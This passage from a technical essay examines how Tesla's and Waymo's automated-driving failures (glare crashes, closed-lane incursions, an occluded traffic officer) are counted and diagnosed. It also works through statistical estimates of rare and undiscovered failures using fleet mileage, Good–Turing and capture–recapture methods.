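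The detection distances would show how much glare shortens the range at which a car detects an obstacle, and whether it can still stop in time. Suppose a car travels at 100 km/h, takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It needs 83 metres to stop, 28 before braking and 55 while braking. If it detects a stopped vehicle at 150 metres in clear conditions and at 60 metres in glare, it can stop in time only in clear conditions. These detection distances are invented, but an engineer could do the same calculation with Tesla's answers.

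The dataset counts would show whether Tesla had enough images of glare to measure its effect. Hüger had too few. NHTSA also asked about changes meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and about their side effects. Software that reacts less readily to hazy images will brake unnecessarily less often, but it may also miss more real hazards.

Tesla was also asked which reduced-visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. Tesla can name only those it has found, and no company could promise that its answer includes all the unknown hazardous scenarios. But to answer the question, a developer has to explain how it searched for these conditions, and an answer of "none" would need a great deal of evidence.

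### Crashes that never reach the count

There were probably more than nine incidents. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing the relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

Searching the cars' logs for moments when the software reported a degraded view would find crashes in glare where the monitor worked but miss many where it failed. In the crashes under investigation, the software allegedly did not report a degraded view, or reported it too late. NHTSA's definition avoids part of this problem because it also accepts crashes where a later assessment or a customer's complaint points to poor visibility. Finding those crashes still depends on someone watching the video or making a complaint.

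The definition also affects the count because it covers only conditions that the vehicle "cannot clear". NHTSA notes that wipers may clear ordinary rain and headlights may deal with darkness. A crash in ordinary rain might therefore not count, and a smear on the windscreen would be a borderline case.

Even a complete count of crashes would not give the crash rate in poor visibility without the distance driven in those conditions. Nine crashes in one billion kilometres of driving with FSD, a figure chosen only for illustration, would be one crash per 111 million km. If 1% of the distance was in poor visibility and all nine crashes happened there, the rate in those conditions would be one per 1.1 million km, a hundred times the overall rate. NHTSA asked for mileage by driving mode but not by visibility, and a car can't log the distance it drove in glare if it doesn't detect the glare. Weather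 records and the position of the sun could give an estimate of that distance.

Outsiders have even less information. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports two deaths in US crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons in its reports. The cars may have braked for obstacles that weren't there or stopped for some unrelated reason, and other developers can't learn from the crashes without knowing which.

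### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo has an advantage over Tesla in collecting field data because it owns its robotaxis and knows which software each one runs. In 2026 its cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction. The table combines Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with two press reports on a second recall: Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

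| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | Six events in Phoenix, in which cars passed ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Freeway restrictions until Waymo had made operational changes |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes | Freeway restrictions, then a recall of 3,871 vehicles and new software between June 16 and 29 |
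| October 1 to November 6 | Eight more closed-lane incidents | A software update on November 6 |
| November 9 | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | A second recall, of 4,488 vehicles, with freeway driving switched off |

The condition therefore recurred after the operational changes in April, the recall software in June and the update in November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting November 11. The department cited recurring entries into active construction zones despite corrective measures, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo then stopped driving on freeways elsewhere too. Waymo told reporters that there had been no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane events and that it was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls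 Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Engineers can anticipate roadworks without running a fleet, but the fleet showed that particular arrangements of signs and cones defeated this system, and that the fixes did not cover the next arrangement. A person would class both passing a ramp sign in Phoenix and driving between cones near San Francisco as "closed lane", but the two may have little in common for the software. Switching off freeway driving avoids the question by shrinking the operational design domain, which ISO 21448 allows, but it makes the car less useful.

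### Perception or planning

Explanations of a perception network can help with these failures only if perception caused them, and Waymo's filing leaves that partly open. Waymo states that the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs, which points to perception. For the Bay Area, it gives the cause as wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. If the cause was wrong prioritisation, the car may have detected that the lane was closed and entered it anyway to avoid a hazard it rated as worse. That would be a planning error, and a heatmap of the camera image could look sensible.

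The June software addressed both possibilities. It was meant to recognize construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might already be in one. Making these changes together is reasonable when the cause is uncertain, but it makes the cause harder to identify afterwards. If the cars had stopped entering closed lanes, nobody outside Waymo could have told which change was responsible.

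Waymo could distinguish a recognition failure from a planning failure by replaying the Bay Area drives in simulation and giving the planner the correct information that the lane is closed, much as IRCA corrects one module at a time. If the simulated car then stays out of the lane, the failure was in recognition, but if it still drives in, the failure was in the planner. In an intermediate case, the software detects every cone correctly but doesn't conclude that the cones close the lane. A test of the cone detector would not reveal this failure, so engineers would have to correct the cone detections and the lane-closure conclusion separately.

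A different recall, filed the same day in November, concerns police officers and others who direct traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal, it followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The car had apparently recognized the signal, so the weakness may lie in how long the software keeps applying an instruction once the officer is out of sight, when a human driver would assume the officer was still there.

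Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a condition that nobody would have listed in advance. "Police officer" and "occlusion" are ordinary entries, but the order of events also matters, and a dataset of single images can't capture it. A simulator could easily reproduce the scene once someone had described it. Nobody had to add the officer or the obstruction to the road, as someone had to add the deer to the simulated search, but the condition was revealed by a collision.

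### How far a fleet has to drive

Suppose a failure occurs on average once per 10 million km. If the rate is constant and failures are independent of each other, the probability of seeing none in a distance of d kilometres is:

P(none) = e^(−d / 10,000,000)

If a condition causes one failure every 10 million km on average, the probability that a fleet has no such failure in 10 million km is e⁻¹, or 0.37. Its engineers might then conclude that the condition doesn't exist. For a 95% chance of at least one failure, the fleet has to drive 30 million km. A hundred test cars that each cover 300 km a day would take about 11 months to drive 10 million km and 2.7 years to drive 30 million.

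Customers accumulate distance much faster. In a post that NHTSA quotes, Tesla states that its worldwide fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that pace it covers 10 million km in about 44 minutes, though much of that driving doesn't use FSD. Tesla infers in the same post that FSD can react safely to any strange scenario, no matter how rare. The distance supports only the weaker conclusion that some Tesla will soon meet the scenario. It doesn't show that anyone will notice or that the software will then improve. Glare, for example, is common, yet the fleet had been driving with cameras alone for about two years before the fatal crash.

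The calculation rests on assumptions that the Waymo events violate. All 13 events in the first recall occurred on three dates, and seven happened on a single day in one metropolitan area. One badly marked closure can cause every robotaxi that passes to fail. If failures come in groups of five, a rate of one failure per 10 million km means one group per 50 million km, so a fleet is much more likely to record no failures. The same is true if engineers recognise only some of the failures. The table shows the probability that a fleet records none.

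| Distance driven | Independent failures, all recognised | Failures in groups of five | One failure in ten recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million km | 37% | 82% | 90% |
| 30 million km | 5% | 55% | 74% |
| 100 million km | Less than 0.01% | 14% | 37% |

The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. Low sun is more common on some routes and at some times of year, so 10 million km driven around Phoenix in summer may provide little evidence about the rate in Oslo in winter. Each software update can also change the rate, so in principle the count of kilometres has to restart after each one.

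This also makes it hard to tell from failure-free driving whether a fix has worked. If an update did nothing, a fleet would still have a 37% chance of driving 10 million km without the failure. If the update halved the failure rate, the chance would be 61%. Driving that far without a failure is therefore only weak evidence that the update worked. A single recurrence shows that a fix is incomplete, and the failure recurred three days after Waymo's November update. In a similar case involving school buses, NHTSA is examining whether a Waymo software update from late 2025 failed to stop the robotaxis from passing buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to Claims Journal.

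### Estimating the share of failures still to come

A developer with a log of failures can estimate how much remains undiscovered without knowing what it is. The method, known as the Good–Turing estimate, uses the failure types that have occurred exactly once:

P(next failure is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N

N is the number of failures in the log, and N₁ is the number whose type appears only once. If the log holds 200 failures and 30 of them are each the only one of their type, the estimate is 30 / 200 = 0.15.

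The reasoning can be illustrated by removing one failure from the log at a time and keeping the other 199. For 170 of the failures, another of the same type remains, so the removed one would not have been a surprise. For the other 30, no failure of the same type remains, so each would have counted as new. So in 15% of cases, the other 199 failures would not have prepared the engineers for the one removed.

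Engineers could track this figure as the fleet drives. If it falls from 15% to 2% over a year, the fleet is mostly repeating known failures. The figure provides information about area 3 that no list of triggering conditions can, because it is an estimate about types that nobody has seen.

The estimate assumes that the failures are independent draws from conditions that stay the same. Seven robotaxis failing at one closure would be closer to one draw than to seven, and an update or a new city changes the conditions. With 200 failures, the true figure could easily be several percentage points higher or lower.

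Deciding what counts as a type is harder. Suppose ten types in the log occurred twice each, and an engineer splits each into two, such as low sun through a clean windscreen and low sun through a smeared one. The number of types seen only once rises from 30 to 50, and the estimate from 15% to 25%, without any new driving. A developer should settle the rule for separating types before looking at the result. Tools that group logged errors automatically would apply the same rule every time, but they might put a new type into an old group because the pictures look alike.

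The estimate also gives every failure the same weight. The 15% could consist of a few fairly likely types of failure or thousands of very rare ones, and it could include both harmless hesitation and fatal collisions.

### Failures that nobody recognises

Both calculations cover only the failures that enter the log. If a detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the pavement, there is no crash, no hard braking and usually no complaint. A failure may also go unrecorded if a supervising driver brakes early and avoids an accident. The Good–Turing estimate of 15% therefore applies to the next recorded failure. A type of failure that is never recorded adds nothing to N₁, so the estimate can fall towards zero while the detector keeps failing in that way.

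Developers can look for such failures by having people label a random sample of all drives, but finding rare conditions this way takes a lot of labeling. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 because of glare, reviewers have to label an average of 10,000 pedestrians to find one such miss. They could sample more heavily from evenings when the car was heading west, but only if they already suspect that the sun is causing misses.

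Comparing two separate searches of the same drives gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. Suppose an automatic search of the logs finds 80 failures, human reviewers find 50, and 20 appear in both results. The automatic search found 20 of the reviewers' 50, or 40%. If it found 40% of all failures, there were 80 / 0.4 = 200 in total, of which the two searches together found 110 and missed 90. The estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If glare hides the same pedestrians from the software and the reviewers, the results will overlap more than those of independent searches, and the true number of missed failures will be higher than 90.
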